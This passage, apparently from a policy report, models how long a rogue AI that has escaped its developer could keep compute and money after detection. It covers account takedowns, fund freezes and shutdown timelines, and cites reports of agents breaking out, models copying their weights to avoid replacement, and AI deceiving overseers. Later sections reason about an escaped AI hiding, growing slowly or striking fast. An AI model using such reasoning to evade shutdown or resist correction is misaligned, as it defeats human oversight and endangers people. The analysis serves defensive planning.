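In the first two situations, one company can carry out most of the shutdown once it knows which copies or accounts to stop. A botnet takedown needs several companies and courts to act together, but it has a definite target. Against something like an insurgency, governments would have to keep up the pressure for years, and might sensibly aim to keep the AI small and poor rather than wait for proof that the last copy was gone.

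An AI may also be in several of these situations at once, as OpenAI's agents were in July. Hugging Face could see only their outside base at Modal, so it could not have known that a shutdown at a single developer would end the attack.

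## How long could a detected AI keep its money and compute?

Nobody has timed the shutdown of a rogue AI that had spread beyond its developer's servers. The estimates below are illustrations made for this report, and they combine figures from real cases with invented ones. They are more useful for identifying which delays matter than for predicting how many days an AI would last.

### Accounts that close and reopen

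Suppose a rented account lasts *L* days on average before the provider closes it, and the AI uses each open account to open *b* new ones a day. Each account then leads to an average of *b* × *L* new ones. The number of open accounts grows only if *b* × *L* is greater than 1.

If providers are equally likely to close any account on any day, the AI's total number of accounts changes at a rate of *b* − 1/*L* per day, where *b* is the number of new accounts it opens per existing account per day and *L* is the average number of days an account lasts. At *b* = 0.2, the AI opens one new account per existing account every five days. If accounts last 3 days on average, the total halves about every 5 days, and an AI that started with 100 accounts would take about five weeks to fall to its last one. If they last 10 days, the total doubles about every 7 days.

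An AI with very few accounts may also lose them all by chance. If accounts last 10 days, an AI with one account has a 50% chance (1 divided by *b* × *L*) of eventually losing it and all the accounts that grew from it. With ten accounts, the chance is about 0.1%, assuming that providers find them independently. Closing a suspicious account therefore does much more to stop the AI if it is the AI's first account than if it is the fiftieth.

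In the hypothetical case of the stolen payment card, the AI's compute doubled every 21 days when nobody interfered. That corresponds to each account producing about one new account per month (*b* = 0.033), so the AI's compute would grow if its accounts lasted more than 30 days. If they lasted 14 days, the median time Mandiant reports for noticing an intruder, its compute would halve about every 18 days. If they lasted 122 days, the median for North Korean IT workers and spies, its compute would double every 28 days.

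Medians can mislead here because *L* is an average. Suppose that 90% of the AI's accounts last 3 days and the other 10% last a year. The average is then 39 days, and the AI grows even though most providers respond quickly. Shrinking the AI requires getting the slowest providers to act.

How fast an AI can open new accounts depends on its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers. The finding about long tasks is already out of date, because the agents that broke out in July kept up an attack for days. Models may still be unable to reliably pass the identity checks at careful providers, but an AI can look for a less careful one, as Claude Mythos 5 did with email providers.

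### Recovering from a large takedown

A takedown that removes a share *f* of the AI's compute leaves 1 − *f* of it. If the remainder doubles at a steady pace, the AI regains its earlier compute after log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) doublings.

| Share removed | Doublings needed | Recovery if it doubles weekly | Recovery if it doubles every 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 7 days | 21 days |
| 75% | 2 | 14 days | 42 days |
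| 94% | 4.1 | 28 days | 85 days |
| 99% | 6.6 | 47 days | 140 days |

An AI that doubled its money and compute every week would recover from a 94% cut in about four weeks. Cutting the last few percent delays recovery the most. Raising the cut from 94% to 99% adds more delay than the first 75% does.

Copying itself probably wouldn't be the AI's bottleneck. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Palisade experiment in which a small model spread from one server to three others in succession. The servers were on three continents, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy kept copying itself at that rate, the AI would undo a 94% cut in under four hours.

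Outside a test, no AI could keep that up for long, because finding or renting each suitable machine would probably take far longer than copying the files. The researchers stopped the chain after the third copy, so nobody knows how far it would have gone.

In practice, booters typically recovered in one or two days, TrickBot was active within three days, and Emotet took about ten months. Emotet returned when another botnet reinstalled it, rather than growing back steadily from surviving machines as the formula assumes. An AI with a stored copy of its weights and a willing helper could return just as suddenly.

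### Money that moves during a delay

If half of the money still within reach moves out of reach each day, a freeze after *t* days would catch a share of 2^(−*t*) of the original amount. That share is 97% after one hour, 50% after one day, and about 3% after five days.

Half a day's warning matters much less if the money moves slowly. If half of it takes a week to leave, 61% is still there after five days. Tether's record suggests that money sometimes moves quickly and sometimes slowly. Among the Ethereum addresses that it froze within a week, 41% of the money had already gone, which implies that half would have left in at most about nine days. Among those it froze after more than six months, 12% was still there, which implies that half took at least about two months to leave. An AI that felt safe would probably move its money slowly, like the second group, whereas a thief who expects a freeze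 moves it quickly, like the first.

The formula applies only to money that somebody can freeze, which excludes bitcoin at an address the AI controls.

A freeze stops the AI's servers only when the AI can no longer pay for them. If the daily rent is higher than the AI's daily income, its savings last for *savings* / (*rent* − *income*) days. Suppose the AI runs 20 installations of Kimi K3, each on 32 chips rented at Hyperstack's price, for a total of about $31,000 a day. If it earns $25,000 a day and has saved $900,000, it can continue for about 150 days.

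| Action | How long the AI can pay for 20 installations |
|---|---|
| None | 150 days |
| Freeze half of the savings | 75 days |
| Block all new income | 29 days |
| Do both | 15 days |

Blocking the AI's income works better than freezing half of its savings in this example, because it was spending nearly everything it earned. Payment companies and customers could therefore matter as much as the banks that hold the savings. But an AI that lost both its income and half of its savings could cut its costs. If it closed 19 of its 20 installations, the remaining $450,000 would pay for the last one for almost ten months.

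### An AI in three places

The table below applies these ideas to an AI on its developer's servers, one on rented accounts and one on dispersed hardware. Each AI has 20 installations when somebody detects it. Its compute doubles every 21 days between shutdowns, and it survives as long as at least one installation is running. If the first round of shutdowns misses some installations, each later round takes as long as the first and reaches the same share.

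| | Developer's own servers | Rented accounts at several providers | Dispersed hardware, uncooperative hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | 1 day to 8 months | 9 hours to 4 months | 2 weeks to 13 months |
| Attribution | Minutes to 1 day | 1 to 10 days | 2 to 11 weeks |
| Decision | 30 minutes to 1 day | Minutes to 3 days | 2 to 20 weeks |
| Execution | 5 hours to 9 days | Minutes to 3 days | 1 to 5 days |
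| Coverage of each round | Nearly 100% | 50% to 90% | 25% to 90% |
| Time from detection until no copy runs | 5.5 hours to 11 days | 2 days to 10 months | 3 months to indefinitely |

The last row leaves out the detection lag. Its lower end assumes the fastest stages and the best coverage, and its upper end assumes the slowest stages and the worst coverage. Real cases would usually fall between the two.

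#### On the developer's servers

The execution times come from two cases. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in under five hours. In OpenAI's July response, the last version of the research model stopped nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident. The 30-minute decision time is OpenAI's new limit for ruling out a false alarm. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives fully automatic shutdown as the company's long-term goal for severe cases, which could make the decision almost immediate.

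Because the developer owns the machines, it should be able to cut off nearly all of the AI's access to them, but it still has to find every means of access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and responders had to remove.

#### On rented accounts

The nine-hour figure is the average time defenders took to detect a phishing attack. The ten-day attribution time is how long Anthropic investigated the attackers who used Claude for espionage. The three-day figure is how long Anthropic took to begin notifying the victims of its own models, and also how long hosts took to reduce the number of hijacked cPanel addresses by 92%. The coverage range runs roughly from the 44% of Binance's stolen money that companies froze to that 92% reduction. The shortest attribution and decision times are guesses about what well-prepared companies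 could do.

In a middle case, each round would take seven days and reach 75% of the AI's compute. The AI would fall from 20 installations to about 6, then 2, and then less than one, so it would last three weeks. The ten-month estimate assumes that each round takes 16 days and reaches only half of the compute, so the AI regains most of its losses between rounds.

#### On dispersed hardware

The longer estimates come from the eleven weeks between the disclosure of Kimwolf's weakness and the seizure of its servers, and from the 139 days the United States took to sanction the company that replaced Aeza. They exclude much slower cases, such as the 22-month preparation against LockBit, because governments would probably treat a rogue AI as more urgent. The two-week figures for attribution and decision are guesses that assume the emergency gets top priority.

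Each round would have to remove more than 62% of the AI's compute for the total to shrink if rounds took 29 days, and more than 92% if they took eleven weeks. Whether that is achievable depends on where the chips are. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that AI chips are easier to track because they are concentrated in relatively few large data centres, but that smuggled chips may have no formal records and governments may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors.

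Barnett proposes moving all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres before a crisis. That would raise coverage and shorten the search, but would also restrict many legitimate owners. Barnett thinks the plan would have to cover even small groups if a dangerous model already existed, because a model that took 10,000 or more GPUs to train can run on a few.

Dispersed hardware might also slow the AI's growth. If GPUs on such machines were so hard to find that the AI's compute doubled only every 90 days, an eleven-week round would need to remove only 45% of that compute to cancel the growth. An AI with uncooperative hosts could therefore last indefinitely without becoming very large.

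None of these estimates covers the time it would take to find stored copies. Barnett argues that even if every copy were gone, governments could not reliably prove it to one another. Such proof is a higher standard than stopping an AI, since officials can shut down every copy they know about without being able to prove that none is left.

### Which delay matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the middle case for rented accounts.

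| Change | Time from detection until no copy runs |
|---|---|
| No change: 7-day rounds, 75% coverage, doubling every 21 days, 20 installations | 21 days |
| Rounds take 3.5 days | 11 days |
| Rounds take 28 days | 196 days |
| Rounds take 42 days or more | Never |
| Coverage is 90% | 14 days |
| Coverage is 50% | 49 days |
| Coverage is 25% | 371 days |
| The AI doubles every 7 days | 35 days |
| The AI has 200 installations | 35 days |

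Of these factors, coverage matters most once it is low. A fall from 90% to 75% adds only a week to the time the AI keeps its resources, but a fall from 50% to 25% adds more than ten months. At about 21%, the AI regrows as fast as institutions shut it down. Longer rounds have a similar effect, and the AI's regrowth matches the shutdowns when rounds last 42 days. A small improvement could therefore save months for an institution near either limit, but getting faster helps little if the institution is already fast and thorough.

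In the table, a tenfold increase in the AI's size adds only two weeks, but this assumes that a larger AI is just as easy to cover, which is unlikely. An AI with 200 installations could spread them over more countries, pay lawyers and attack the people trying to stop it. If its size reduced coverage from 75% to 25%, it would last for well over a year. That would be consistent with the warning by Somani and colleagues that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

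Detecting the AI sooner would shorten its total running time more than any of these changes. An AI that started with one installation and doubled every 21 days would have 20 after 91 days. If somebody detected it then, the response would shut it down on day 112 in the middle case. Halving the length of each round would move the shutdown to around day 102. Halving the detection lag instead would move it to day 59, because the response would start earlier, when the AI had fewer than five installations.

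This comparison holds only if the response can shrink the AI. If coverage is below the limit, institutions that detect the AI earlier will fight a smaller one but still lose. To win, they would first need access to more of the machines.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a 2026 Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, points out that a capable AI could also deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data. This might slow several stages of the shutdown at once. Multiplying the probabilities of each failure as if they were independent would make that combination look much less likely than it is.

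### Comparing the estimates with published ones

Researchers have mostly described the conditions under which a shutdown would fail, and seldom how long one would take. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting power probably won't work if an AI can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. The account model is a numerical version of much the same condition. Colgan and colleagues also write that some agents already seem able to move to almost any device. That may be true of the lightweight software that directs an agent, but a large model still needs powerful chips.

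The paper lists six increasingly severe responses, from monitoring to disconnecting a data centre from the electricity grid, and explains how each could fail. It concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly. Even if they could, backup generators might keep the AI running. On-site power kept data centres running in two recent grid disconnections. Cutting the power is therefore unlikely to shorten the estimates for rented accounts, where the cloud company can stop the servers itself.

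Most published durations come from exercises and fiction. Players in the Washington exercise based on *AI 2027* took a few months to shut AI down internationally, which is close to the shortest estimate for dispersed hardware. In the RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues describe, attribution came after a week's delay, which is within the range for rented accounts. Both figures depend on the organisers' assumptions, so they may match the estimates by coincidence.

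*What if Agent 4 breaks out*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares four fictional stories in which AI systems escape. In one, an AI escapes unnoticed, helps to start a conflict between the United States and China, and defeats the surviving humans about a year and a half after its training. In another, an AI eliminates humanity within a month of its arrival. In that story, an attempt to lock down the internet mainly stops law-abiding companies. The post explicitly does not judge which story is most plausible. The stories are most useful for showing how much the time available depends on whether the AI can improve itself and act in the physical world.

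### How long a slow plan has

An AI can pursue a slow plan for as long as it stays undetected, plus the time after detection that its remaining resources stay above what it needs. That amount depends on its goal. One installation may be enough for survival, but an AI that needs ten for its plan would have too few after the first round in the middle case, which leaves it with six. It would have lost its chance of finishing the plan on schedule two weeks before its last copy stopped.

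Faster responses shorten the time a rogue AI keeps its money and compute after it is detected. If the AI can predict these responses, they may also change how it behaves before detection. It might give up its plan, hide better or strike early.

#### The case for deterrence

Suppose an AI's plan takes a year and has a 0.5% chance of being detected each day, which leaves a 16% chance that it stays hidden. If the response is slow and the AI still has a 60% chance of completing the plan after detection, its overall chance of success is 66%. If a faster response cuts that 60% to 10%, the overall chance falls to 24%. An AI that had something to lose might then prefer to keep working for its developer.

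A response fast enough to end a plan once the AI is detected does the most harm to long plans, because the AI has to avoid detection every day. With the same daily risk of detection, a plan that takes a month has an 86% chance of staying hidden.

But an AI can be deterred only if it considers the consequences. In July, OpenAI's agents took great risks to get a better score on a test. Air and colleagues cite earlier research in which over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. They also cite a study in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to other servers when told they would be replaced. An AI that expects to be deleted anyway might accept a 24% chance of success. Deterrence would work better on an AI that could expect to keep running if it behaved well.

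#### The case that it rewards hiding

If detected AIs are usually shut down, an AI has more to gain from avoiding detection. It might grow more slowly, spend less or stop doing anything that could attract attention. The fictional AI in the Alignment Forum post lies low after its escape to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of GPUs. An AI that survives a quick response could also learn which behaviour sets off alarms.

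However, an AI that grows slowly to stay hidden gives investigators more time to find it. Suppose it needs ten doublings to reach the size it wants, and each takes 21 days. With a 0.5% daily risk of detection, it has a 35% chance of going unnoticed for the full 210 days. If it grows half as fast and halves its daily risk, it needs 420 days and still has a 35% chance. Growing slowly improves its chances only if the daily risk falls by a larger factor than the time increases. Meanwhile, other AI systems improve, and investigators get better at finding it.

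The more serious worry is that hiding would make the danger harder to judge. Institutions might catch every careless AI within hours and conclude that their defences work, even though a careful one has gone undetected.

#### The case that it encourages a fast strike

An AI that expects any slow plan to fail might act before anyone finds it. Suppose the AI in the example above could also attempt a fast strike with a 30% chance of success. It would choose the slow plan if that had a 66% chance of success, but it would choose the strike if faster responses cut the slow plan's chance to 24%.

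The AI's best chance of success has still fallen, from 66% to 30%. It could have struck all along, so making the slow plan worse cannot improve its chances. It might also have to strike before it was ready, which would make failure more likely.

People could still be worse off if the AI switched from a slow plan to a strike, even if the strike were less likely to succeed. Both plans might usually fail, but a failed slow plan may end with some closed accounts and frozen money, whereas a failed strike might kill many people.

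This argument depends on whether the AI can carry out a fast strike. Faster responses mostly work as intended against an AI that needs months to gather compute. They make little difference if the AI could already win within hours, because it doesn't need a slow plan. The danger of pushing an AI into a strike is greatest when a strike is possible but risky. Protecting the likely targets of a strike would reduce that danger without making the slow plan any safer for the AI.

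The choice also changes once somebody has detected the AI. The AI then knows, or may soon learn, that its time is limited, and it could strike on any day before the shutdown. A faster response reduces the danger in this case, so institutions would do best to prepare quietly and cut off as much as possible at once. The owners of Stark Industries had twelve days' warning of the sanctions against them and used the time to keep their business alive, but an AI that was ready to strike might use such a warning to attack.
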